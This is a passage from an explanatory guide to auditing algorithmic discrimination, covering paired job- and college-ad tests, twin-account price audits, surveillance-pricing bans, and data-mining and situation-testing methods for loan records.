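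Even a clear test result does not establish who is liable. Imana and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Title VII, the US law on job discrimination, covers advertising platforms. A platform might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects it from liability for other people's content. That protection is less likely to apply if the skew comes entirely from the platform's own algorithm.

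### For-profit and public colleges

The same design works for race and for offers other than jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black people made up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. The researchers chose colleges that admitted at least about half of applicants and offered online degrees, so neither grades nor distance should have mattered much. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina.

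With neutral pictures, the audience for the for-profit college's advertisement had a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five of them after Holm's correction. When the researchers used the kind of advertisement that the colleges ran, with a student's face, the gap for one pair of colleges grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. A further test covered colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, including DeVry University. The audience for DeVry's advertisement was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University's.

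Here the people who saw an advertisement more often may have been worse off. Studies that the researchers cite found that students at for-profit colleges earn less and default on their loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. A Black user who sees an advertisement for a for-profit college instead of a public one misses the better offer. The researchers argue that Meta could be liable for disparate impact, and a lawsuit, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, now challenges how Meta delivers college advertisements.

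### Tests in Europe and on Google

European campaigners and journalists have run simpler tests. Turner reports in *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads* that, in a UK experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, 96% of the people who saw a Facebook advertisement for a mechanic were men, and 95% of those who saw one for a nursery nurse were women. The group then ran real job advertisements in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. Ekklesia reports that, across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teachers' jobs. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for receptionists' jobs.

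AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a truck-driving advertisement that Facebook showed to 4,864 men and 386 women. For the investigation, journalists bought job advertisements in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain, and found the same pattern in every country. Journalismfund.eu reports that the effect was visible on Google but may have been smaller.

None of these tests holds qualifications constant, so a platform could reply that few women in these countries have a truck licence. The tests are still useful under EU law, because a firm must justify a rule once statistics show that it causes a particular disadvantage. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Meta's delivery of job advertisements was indirect sex discrimination, according to the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

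In 2025, Imana and colleagues adapted the paired method to run the same advertisement with and without Meta's system for correcting skew. Corpus and Koenecke did not use a second advertisement for comparison. They examined data from April to November 2024 on the state agency's Google Search campaign for small businesses, mentioned earlier. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google consistently delivered more of the advertisements to users it had labelled male.

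An evaluation like this can't separate the effects of the platform's predictions from those of competition or real differences in response. But it tests the campaign people actually see, and Corpus and Koenecke point out that the expense and work of a paired audit discourage ordinary advertisers from running one. Imana and colleagues spent nearly 5,000 dollars on their job advertisements in 2021, after several months of preparation.

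### How a paired audit can go wrong

A gap of zero doesn't prove that nobody lost out, although this is the most common misreading. If the platform shows both driver jobs to an audience that is 80% men, the gap and z are both zero. The method detects only how differently the platform treats the two advertisements, so an auditor should also compare each audience with the people targeted. If there is a gap, it doesn't show which advertisement is skewed. Adding a neutral advertisement helps with this, and Ali and colleagues did so by running one that simply linked to Google.

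The effect of competition doesn't always cancel out when two advertisements are compared. In the auction described earlier, rivals scored 0.40 for a woman's slot and 0.30 for a man's. Suppose an employer bids 5 dollars for each of two job advertisements, both with a quality score of 0.05, and the platform predicts a response rate of 8% for the first and 6% for the second, for men and women alike. The first scores 0.45 and wins both slots. The second scores 0.35 and wins only the man's. The first advertisement's audience is half women and the second's is all men, though the platform predicted no difference between the sexes for either.

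This is still exclusion, but it is caused by the higher price of reaching women, not by a stereotype about the job. The auditor should check whether the two advertisements cost about the same to show and drew similar response rates overall. In this example, popularity can at most raise the share of women in an advertisement's audience to their share of the people targeted, so it would not explain why the advertisements for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 85% women.

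Unequal budgets can also distort a test. Ali and colleagues found that larger budgets reach a higher share of women, so two advertisements with different budgets would reach different shares of women even if the platform treated them alike. Equal budgets solve this, but a test at 50 dollars may not predict who would see the advertisement if an employer spent 5,000.

The campaign goal also affects who is shown an advertisement. In their main job tests, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the skew narrowed for all three jobs and was no longer statistically significant in two of the nine runs. An auditor should test both goals. If the skew appears only when the advertiser asks for applications, the platform can say it did what the advertiser wanted. That defence is much weaker if the skew persists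 when the advertiser asks only to reach as many people as possible.

Using location to stand in for race introduces errors. Ali and colleagues had to discard about 10% of the deliveries in their tests, which went to people outside the chosen areas, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved. Larger areas can add to the errors. When Imana and colleagues used Florida and North Carolina instead of areas within one state, the audience for the same for-profit college was about 52% Black on one list and 70% on the flipped one. They suspected that people in the two states used the platform differently. The comparison between the two colleges still held, but either figure alone would have been misleading.

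Platform rules limit what an auditor can try. Most platforms forbid experimental user accounts, which is one reason to work as an advertiser, but advertisers face rules too. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out their audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, and the platform rejected this because a job advertisement may not target one sex. Meta also refuses to run housing, job and credit advertisements unless the advertiser labels them as such, and it applies its corrective system to the labelled ones. A paired test of such advertisements in the United States today therefore measures delivery after that correction, and its results will not be comparable with results from 2019 or 2021.

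### Does skew just reflect what people want to see?

Platforms say they match people with advertisements that suit them. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". Sometimes this is a fair description. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop, and few people would object to that difference.

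But Ali and colleagues also showed that pictures can skew delivery without any reaction from viewers. They took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent, so that viewers saw only a blank white square. The advertisements were otherwise identical. Among all US users, the "male" pictures reached about 60% men and the "female" ones about 45%, roughly the same as when the pictures were visible. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software must have analyzed them and predicted who would like them.

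In another test, Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement after six and a half hours. The audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

These tests show where the skew comes from, but the system's guesses about people's interests may still be right. Women may be more interested in working for Instacart than for Domino's, and the pizza and grocery pair can't rule this out because it controls for qualifications but not interest. The relevance argument may therefore still explain how the system works, but it is a much weaker legal defence, because being less likely to click on an advertisement does not make anyone less able to deliver a pizza.

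Response rates don't settle whether relevance explains who sees an advertisement. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, women clicked more often than men, which suggests that Facebook was not simply following interest. But Facebook chose which women saw the advertisement and may have picked those most likely to click. A proper test would show the job to a random sample of the targeted men and women and compare how many apply. Outside auditors can't do this because the platform always decides who sees their advertisements, but a platform that relies on relevance as its defence could run the test itself.

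## Test whether people are quoted different prices

Even if an advertisement reaches everyone, people may get different terms. Suppose Bob and Alice both look at a $100 coffee machine on the same website. The shop's software predicts that Bob will leave without buying, so it shows him a coupon for $20 off. It predicts that Alice will buy anyway, so it leaves her out of the discount. She can't tell, because her price looks like any other, and the shop records her as a satisfied customer.

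Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set the price or discount they are offered. Critics and recent US laws call it surveillance pricing. An outsider can test for it in most shops, because the price there shouldn't depend on who is buying. Testing loan prices requires the lender's own records, because a lender may charge riskier borrowers more.

### Four reasons why two people see different prices

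Many firms change prices over time, as airlines do when a flight fills up. Some test prices by randomly assigning them to customers to learn how much people will pay. Others publish discounts for groups such as students. Firms that personalise prices use what they know or guess about each customer, usually without saying so. An auditor can tell these four practices apart by comparing the prices shown to two identical accounts, or twins, and then to two accounts that differ in one trait.

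| Cause of the difference | Twins, same moment | Accounts that differ in one trait, same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Prices change with time | Same price | Same price |
| Random price test | Often different prices | Often different prices, but the trait doesn't predict who pays more |
| Group discount | Same price | Different prices if the trait is the published condition |
| Personalised pricing | Same price | Different prices, and the trait predicts who pays more |

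Prices based on location can be hard to classify. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which a 55-inch television on Target's app cost 499 or 599 dollars, depending on whether the phone was inside the store or in its car park. Anyone in the same place would have seen the same price, as with a group discount, but Target had not published the condition. In 2022 Target paid 5 million dollars to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys over such differences, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

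### How to run a price audit

1. Choose one trait that the firm could observe, such as the delivery address, the type of phone or past purchases. Write down in advance which accounts you expect to pay more.
2. Set up a baseline account, a twin that matches it in every way, and a treated account that differs only in the chosen trait. Make several of each.
3. Request the same products from the same store at the same moment from all the accounts. Vary which account goes first.
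4. Record the list price, any discount, the fees and the final price, with a screenshot.
5. Cover many products and repeat the test on other days.
6. Count how often the treated account's price differs from the baseline, and subtract how often the twin's does.

The twins measure noise, meaning price differences unrelated to the trait. Without them, an auditor who finds different prices on 18 of 100 products can't tell whether two identical people would see at least as many differences.

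According to Smalley, the New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone battery was low. An auditor could easily test this by requesting the same ride from two phones at 90% charge and two at 10%. A reporter in San Francisco tested hotel prices by changing only a browser's location, and found that customers in Phoenix and the Midwest would pay less than San Franciscans for the same rooms in New York.

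Where a site forbids invented accounts, auditors can recruit volunteers instead. Volunteers have real profiles, with years of purchases that an invented account lacks. But any two volunteers differ in many ways, so it is much harder to tell which trait caused a difference in price.

### A worked example

An auditor wants to know whether an online grocer's prices depend on the customer's neighbourhood. The baseline account and its twin have addresses in one neighbourhood, and the treated account has an address in another neighbourhood served by the same store. She checks the prices of 100 products on all three accounts. The baseline's prices differ from its twin's on 6 products and from the treated account's on 18.

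excess = 18% − 6% = 12 points

z = 0.12 ÷ √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 100) = 0.12 ÷ 0.045 = 2.7

This z-score is above the usual threshold of 1.96. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the true excess could be from 3 to 21 points. Since both comparisons use the same 100 products, a stricter test uses only the products where one comparison shows a difference and the other does not. It gives a z-score between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on how many products differ in both comparisons, so the result still holds.

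But both calculations treat each product as a separate trial, which is wrong if the grocer sorts accounts instead of products. Suppose it puts every new account at random into one of two price groups, whose prices differ on 18 products. The twins land in the same group half the time, and when they do, the treated account lands in the other group half the time. One audit in four would then find no difference between the twins and 18 differences for the treated account, even though the address had no effect. An auditor can reduce this risk by using more accounts, but not by checking more products. With five accounts at each address, the chance that all five from the first neighbourhood land in the cheaper group and all five from the second land in the more expensive one is 1 in 1,024.

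The count of 18 also doesn't show who pays more. If the treated account's price is higher on nine products and lower on nine, people in the second neighbourhood may pay no more overall, so the auditor should also compare the total cost of the basket.

Suppose she finds that the second address adds 5% to a 100-dollar basket. She has shown that the address affects the price, but not that a protected group pays more. For that she needs to know who lives where. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A live in neighbourhoods like the second one, group B pays 103 dollars on average and group A pays 101. That could support a claim of indirect discrimination under the EU's Race Equality Directive, though the grocer could try to justify the difference by its costs. US federal civil rights law offers no such claim for grocery prices or discounts.

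ProPublica found in 2015 that The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged different prices for online tutoring in different zip codes, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to be quoted a higher price. The company said its prices reflected its costs and local competition.

If the accounts show no excess difference in price, the auditor has ruled out only the trait she tested. The grocer might ignore addresses but still use purchase history to set prices.

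### What price studies have found

In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Aniko Hannak and co-authors at Northeastern University used the twin method to compare what over 300 real users saw with what a control browser saw. They found personalised prices or personalised ordering of results on 9 of 16 shopping and travel sites, though the sites have changed since.

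Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a study of Uber and Lyft in Chicago that found higher fares for trips linked to lower-income and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Lyft calls the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on the make-up of neighbourhoods. That objection is fair if the question is whether Lyft looks at the rider's race, but it doesn't address whether people in those neighbourhoods pay more.

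In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published initial findings about companies that sell pricing tools to retailers. Today's General Counsel's *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (2025) lists the six companies that supplied the information, including Mastercard and McKinsey. According to the FTC, firms can use a person's precise location, browser history and mouse movements to offer people different prices for the same goods. One of its examples was a cosmetics company that targets promotions by skin tone, a proxy for race.

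The staff examined what the tools can do and did not measure what shoppers paid. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who now chairs the agency, voted against publishing the findings. In his dissent, he pointed out that the staff said they had yet to identify "more definitive impacts to prices".

The largest public test of grocery prices is *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, while researchers guided them by video call or in person. The researchers analysed the 193 complete submissions, which covered five Safeway and Target stores.

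They found that Instacart showed 74% of the items at more than one price. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. Prices that just changed over time during the test would not produce such groups.

The researchers estimate that the difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. This is 7% of the $17,424 that such a family spends, by Instacart's figures, so it is the gap between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. If Instacart assigns prices at random and changes the tests often, few families would pay that much extra.

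Whether shoppers paid too much or missed a discount depends on the store. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest price, while 8% saw it at $3.99. Most people there were paying the usual price without knowing of a lower one. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% got one of the two lowest totals.

The study found small price differences by race, gender, age and income, but none were statistically meaningful. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal data. But the volunteers were not representative of the country, and with 193 people spread over five tests, the study could have missed a small gap.

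Instacart ended the price tests on December 22, 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. It said in its announcement that the tests were never surveillance pricing, and that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time now see the same prices. It also said it will keep offering promotions and discounts, and it had told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on these. A new audit should look at coupons first, because that part of Instacart's pricing can still depend on personal data.

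The ride-hailing study by Consumer Reports also suggests that discounts contribute to price differences. In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers priced the same trips at nearly the same moment. On 30 routes in 17 states, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50%. In Atlanta, 37 people checked one Lyft trip within the same minute. The fare was about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts and ranged from $2.28 to $14.99 after them.

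Uber and Lyft say they don't use personal data to set base fares, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute this. The companies attribute the gaps to a market that changes by the second, and Lyft adds that dozens of people checking one route could have raised the price themselves. The study didn't control for the supply of drivers. It would also have been stronger if it had compared phones with the same history side by side, to show how much fares vary on their own. But random changes in the market would rarely give dozens of people only one of two fares, as happened in Atlanta.

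Uber and Lyft do use personal data for discounts. Economists at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to about 21% in 2025. Some advertised discounts don't save the rider money. One Uber customer saw a fare cut from $82.08 to $65.95, while another paid $65.95 for the same trip with no discount. An auditor should therefore compare final prices and ignore the advertised saving.

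Public evidence of personalised pricing is therefore thin. The two recent studies show that people often see different prices for the same thing, but neither traced the differences to data about the person or showed that a protected group paid more. Patents and pricing tools are evidence of what firms could do. Smalley also calls the public evidence limited and notes that lawmakers are acting anyway.

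### Bans

| Place | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Passed in April 2026 | Bans personalised pricing in grocery stores |
| Connecticut | Signed in 2026 | Bans some forms of personalised pricing |
| New Jersey | Signed in 2026 | Bans it for groceries and lets shoppers sue |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Bans it for groceries and other essentials |
| New York City | Council passed it on November 12, 2026 | Bans it online and in stores, with fines of up to 1,000 dollars per transaction |
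| New York State | Legislature passed it in June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November | Bans it online and in stores, with exceptions |

Maryland's ban was the first in the country, according to the law firm Steptoe. According to Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*, Seattle still allows many kinds of discount but requires firms to be more open about them and limits how they may profile customers. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for its ban, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it. Advocates worry that Governor Kathy Hochul could weaken the state bill with amendments before it takes effect.

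The state bill does not ban digital price tags, according to *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026). A shop can use these tags to change prices quickly, but everyone standing at the shelf sees the same price.

New York City's ban covers prices that an algorithm sets using personal data, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Instacart describes its price tests as random, and truly random tests would probably fall outside that definition. To prove a violation, the city will need evidence of what data the firm used, and a price audit can supply only part of that evidence.

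Discounts are a larger gap in the ban. The council exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty programmes. If a shop lists the coffee machine at 80 dollars and charges Alice 100 because of her profile, it breaks the ban. If it lists the machine at 100 dollars and sends Bob a 20-dollar coupon, Alice still pays 100 dollars, but the shop can argue that the coupon is exempt. In that case, the ban will help Alice only if the city decides that a discount she can't see is not transparent.

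### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty allows a firm to personalise prices if it tells customers. New York State requires many companies to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Since 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

In August 2026 the FTC proposed a similar approach for the whole United States. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the proposal would not make personalised pricing illegal in itself, but that where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, a firm should disclose that the price is personalised and on what basis. Ferguson has said that the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. According to Willkie (2026), the proposal's examples of pricing that would worry the agency include a delivery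 company that charges more to someone who can't easily leave home and a hotel that charges more to a guest travelling to a funeral. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't distinguish ordinary loyalty discounts from exploitative personalisation. The public had until September 25 to comment.

Unlike a ban that exempts discounts, a notice can cover coupons as well as prices. It also gives auditors a list of firms to test. But Groundwork Collaborative points out that New York's notice leaves out what data the company used and whether it raised or lowered the price. Alice would learn that the shop used her data to set her price, but not that Bob paid 80 dollars. A notice that also gave the lowest price offered to anyone that day would be much more useful to her, though firms would resist it.

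More evidence may come from the nine companies that the FTC ordered on October 28 to explain how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to describe the data, tools and procedures it uses, so the answers are due around mid-December. The orders are part of a market study, and the FTC has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

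### Can personal discounts help poorer buyers?

Many economists argue that charging people different prices can help poorer customers. Suppose a product costs a firm 10 dollars to supply. Fifty richer customers would pay up to 50 dollars for it, and fifty poorer ones up to 25. If the firm must charge everyone the same price, it makes a profit of 2,000 dollars by selling to the richer customers at 50 dollars, but only 1,500 by selling to everyone at 25. It therefore charges 50 dollars, and the poorer customers go without. If it can send the poorer customers a coupon that lowers their price to 24 dollars, its profit rises to 2,700 dollars, they get the product, and the richer customers still pay 50.

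But the result depends on how much the richer customers would pay. If their limit is 35 dollars, the firm earns 1,250 dollars at that price and 1,500 at 25, so it would choose a single price of 25, which already serves everyone. Personalised prices would then only let the firm charge richer customers 10 dollars more, and the poorer ones would gain nothing.

Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study by University of Chicago professors Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, which found that personalised prices would be lower for more than 60% of customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. The professors also found that customers lost money overall, because those who paid more lost more than the others gained. ZipRecruiter's customers were employers, so the study is weak evidence about poor households.

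A more serious problem with the economists' case is that people will pay more when they have no alternative, even if they aren't wealthy. Consumer Reports interviewed a legally blind 75-year-old woman near Las Vegas who feels "trapped" because she has few other ways to travel. A firm that predicts what she will accept might charge her more than a richer neighbour with a car. Instacart's tools let retailers target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store, so people with few shops nearby may get fewer discounts.

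Restaurants on Uber Eats can offer discounts based on a customer's searches and past orders. An Uber spokesperson told Kim that New York City's ban would make it harder for restaurants with small marketing budgets to compete with chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the ban would not affect discounts.

Firms could help settle the question by publishing who receives their discounts, broken down by neighbourhood income. If poorer areas get more discounts, that would support the economists' case. Uber and Lyft publish neither the data nor the factors behind their discounts, which Uber calls "sensitive intellectual property".

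## Search decision records for unequal treatment

Paired advertisements and twin accounts test a suspicion about one trait. A regulator that obtains a bank's loan files may not suspect any particular trait, but it wants to know whether the bank treated any group worse. It has a table of each applicant's age, income, address and loan purpose, along with the bank's decision.

As the iTutor case showed, comparing all women with all men can dilute a gap, so the regulator also has to compare groups defined by combinations of traits. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, describes a lender that shows no sex discrimination overall but makes it extremely hard for older women to get car loans. A table with twenty columns allows millions of these combinations.

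### Rules and extended lift

In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) proposed a way for software to search these combinations for groups that a firm had treated badly. The three computer scientists used data mining, which means looking for patterns in large sets of records. Firms already used it to find their best customers.

The software searches the decision records for classification rules, such as "if an applicant is Black and lives in New York, the bank refuses the loan". Each rule links a group (Black applicants) and a context (living in New York) to an outcome (refusal). A rule's confidence is the share of people in that group and context who got that outcome. The auditor supplies the list of groups, which can include combinations such as older women.

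High confidence proves little by itself, because the bank may refuse nearly everybody in that context. Extended lift allows for this:

extended lift = confidence of the rule with the group ÷ confidence of the same rule without the group

In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, a lender assigns 25% of people in New York to its bad credit class, which here means refusal. For Black people in New York the figure is 75%, so the extended lift is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. The auditor chooses a threshold and examines every rule whose extended lift reaches it.

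Extended lift understates the gap between the group and everyone else, because the 25% refusal rate includes the Black applicants. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants are Black. The bank refuses 15 of those 20 (75%) and 10 of the other 80 (12.5%), so it refuses Black applicants six times as often as the rest.

An auditor should also calculate the lift for both the good and the bad outcome, because a gap that looks small in one can be large in the other. Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on a public set of 1,000 German bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Among customers with no current account who wanted to buy a used car, 96.3% had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women among them who were married, separated or divorced. The lift is 0.88 for good ratings but 4.15 for bad ratings (15.4% against 3.7%).

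### Finding a proxy with census data

Many tables have no column for race, and a firm may have deleted it to avoid discriminating. Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting it is not enough to prevent discrimination, because outside data can link a rule that doesn't mention race to a racial group. Suppose the bank refuses 95% of applicants from one New York postcode, and census data show that 80% of the people there are Black. If 100 people apply from this postcode and 80 of them are Black, the bank accepts five. Even if all five are Black, it has refused 75 of the 80 Black applicants, or 94%. That is at least 3.7 times the city's refusal rate of 25%. The auditor can work this out without knowing any applicant's race.

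This calculation works only in stark cases. If half of 100 applicants were Black and the bank refused 60 of the 100, all 40 it accepted could be Black. The auditor could be sure only that the bank had refused 10 of the 50 Black applicants, which is below the city's rate. The calculation also assumes that applicants resemble residents. If the bank's advertising had reached mainly the white people in the first postcode and only 10 of the 100 applicants were Black, the auditor could be sure of only 5 refusals among them at the same 95% refusal rate.

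White applicants from the first postcode also do badly, since the bank refuses at least 15 of the 20. A comparison within the postcode might therefore show no gap, because controlling for a variable that itself shuts people out can hide the exclusion. Comparing the postcode with the whole city keeps the problem visible, though the bank may still have a lawful reason for it, such as lower incomes there.

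### Chance findings in a search of millions of rules

Ruggieri and colleagues ran their software on the 1,000 German records and extracted 1.45 million rules that named a listed group, using only patterns that covered at least 1% of customers. When they lowered the minimum to 0.3%, they extracted 20 million. Even the larger search took less than 12 minutes, so the hard part is deciding which rules are meaningful.

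One rule with a lift of 9 concerned 18 customers with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. Only two were over 52, and they were also the only two with bad ratings. If the bad ratings had fallen at random among the 18, they would have landed on the two older customers once in 153 tries. That would be persuasive if the auditor had already suspected age discrimination in this group. But a search of a million rules with the same odds would find about 6,500 such patterns by luck.

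*Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added a significance test for each rule. The auditor must also allow for the number of rules tested. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 1.45 million rules raises the required z-score to about 5.4, which two customers out of 18 could never produce. A strict correction therefore discards the small subgroups that the search was meant to find.

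A better approach is to split the records at random, search one half, and write down the 20 most suspicious rules. The auditor then tests only those 20 on the other half, where the strongest needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025. Rules that cover only a handful of people will still fail this test, but someone can check them by reading the loan files, since two files can be read in an hour.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini point out in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* that the order of the list matters, because inspectors have time for only the top few rules. Suppose a bank refuses 4% of one group and 1% of everyone else in one context, and 60% and 30% in another. Ranking by ratio puts the first context on top. Ranking by difference puts the second on top, because the group has 30 extra refusals per hundred applicants there, compared with 3 in the first.

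### Situation testing

A rule describes a group, but a court often wants to know about one person. In a traditional situation test, investigators send out pairs of people who differ only in a protected characteristic, for example to ask about the same flat. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned this into an algorithm for past records in 2011. For each refused applicant in the protected group, it works as follows:

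1. Find the *k* applicants from the same group who are most similar to her.
2. Find the *k* most similar applicants from outside the group.
3. Subtract the refusal rate in the outside set from the rate in her own group's set.
4. Flag her case if the gap exceeds a threshold.

Suppose *k* is 10, the threshold is 0.2, and the bank refused 7 of the 10 similar women and 3 of the 10 similar men. The gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm flags the case.

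With only ten people on each side, chance could account for much of that gap. A lower limit for the true gap, at 95% confidence, is

gap − 1.64 × √((p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ *k*)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. Here it is 0.06, so the auditor can be fairly confident that there is some gap but not that it exceeds 0.2. If the bank had refused 21 of 30 women and 9 of 30 men, the gap would still be 0.4, but the lower limit would be just above 0.2. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, note that 30 is a common number in situation tests without algorithms. A larger *k* reduces the noise but brings in people who are less like the applicant. If *k* is large enough to include everybody, the test just gives the overall difference in refusal rates.

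"Similar" also needs a definition, because it isn't obvious whether a man who earns 3,000 dollars more than the applicant is a closer match than one with three more years in his job. The algorithm needs a distance function, a formula that turns such differences into one number, and *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) lists this as a drawback of the approach. It also describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight each fact should have. That avoids arbitrary weights, but an auditor should check which facts get the most weight. If the weights are learned from the decisions of a bank that relied heavily on postcodes, the algorithm may compare people only with others in the same postcode and miss the redlining.

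### Comparing her with the man she might have been

Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men on the same salary. This treats her salary as a neutral fact, even if women earn less partly because of past discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri's alternative uses a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects other attributes, to estimate what her salary and savings would have been if she were a man. It then compares women similar to her with men similar to that estimate.

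They tested this on 5,000 invented loan applicants, generated so that being a woman lowered salary and account balance. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000 dollars. With *k* at 15 and any gap counted, the ordinary method flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and the causal method flagged 288, including all 55.

For the women whom only the causal method flagged, the bank had refused 92% of similar women on average. It had also refused 99% of men with similar figures, so the ordinary method did not flag these women. The causal method compared them with men who earned about 11,000 dollars more, and the bank had refused only 5% of those men.

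The bank's formula ignores sex, so a man and a woman with identical figures always get the same decision. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the 55 ordinary flags as proof of direct discrimination. The flags seem to come from women just below the cut-off whose nearest male neighbours were, on average, just above it.

The causal flags are harder to judge, because the bank can answer that it did not set anybody's salary. They fit better with indirect discrimination, where the bank may defend its formula if it needs it to predict repayment. They also depend on the assumed equations. Assuming a larger effect of sex on pay would make the comparison men richer and produce more flags. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no model is known to be true, and treat theirs as a view the parties have agreed on. In a real dispute the parties may not agree, so an auditor should report the results under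 several models.

The causal method also shows that an auditor can miss cases by testing traits one at a time. Alvarez and Ruggieri applied their own admissions formula to data on 21,790 US law school applicants. When they tested race and sex separately and counted only non-white women flagged in both tests, they found 8 cases. When they treated non-white women as a single group, they found 130. They say that EU discrimination law recognises only claims that treat the traits separately.

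More recent work tries to explain how a decision came about. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) compares people with their causal counterparts and extracts rules from the differences. In a test on a hiring program with known discrimination built in, it recovered the path from ethnicity to college rank to hiring. Switching some candidates from a favoured ethnicity to another worsened their college rank, which reversed the hiring decision. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) looks for the conditions under which a neural network discriminates against whole clusters of people. Both methods, like that of Alvarez and Ruggieri, need the model itself as well as a table of its decisions.

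*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses the decisions to estimate how unfairly each applicant was treated. It found discrimination against Black applicants concentrated in certain customer-facing occupations. Mild errors in the method's assumptions barely changed the estimates, but severe ones changed them substantially.

Courts have little experience with these methods. Alvarez and Ruggieri observe that causal methods are still confined to academia, and Ruggieri and Turini argue in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that lawyers and practitioners will accept discovery methods only after researchers supply case studies and a settled procedure. For now, an auditor does best to treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

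### Hide suspicious patterns or show them?

Software that finds a discriminatory rule can suppress it or show it to a person. Suppression suits a bank that wants its staff to ignore a fixed list of traits. *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (Berendt and Preibusch, 2014) argues that a fixed list misses new kinds of discrimination. For example, a firm might treat men and women alike but penalise mothers. Being a parent hardly reveals a person's sex, so a filter looking for proxies for sex may not flag parenthood. Someone has to notice the pattern and create the category "mother".

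Berendt and Preibusch tested both approaches on 215 people in the United States, recruited online and randomly assigned to one of six conditions. Half played bank clerks and decided whether to grant loans. The others played staff at an anti-discrimination agency and predicted whether the bank would grant them. Everyone saw rules from an invented data-mining tool, with instructions not to discriminate by nationality, age, gender or marital status. One version of the tool hid the rules that used these traits, another marked them in red, and a third showed them unmarked. In the assessed tasks, using every rule led to the opposite answer from ignoring the forbidden ones.

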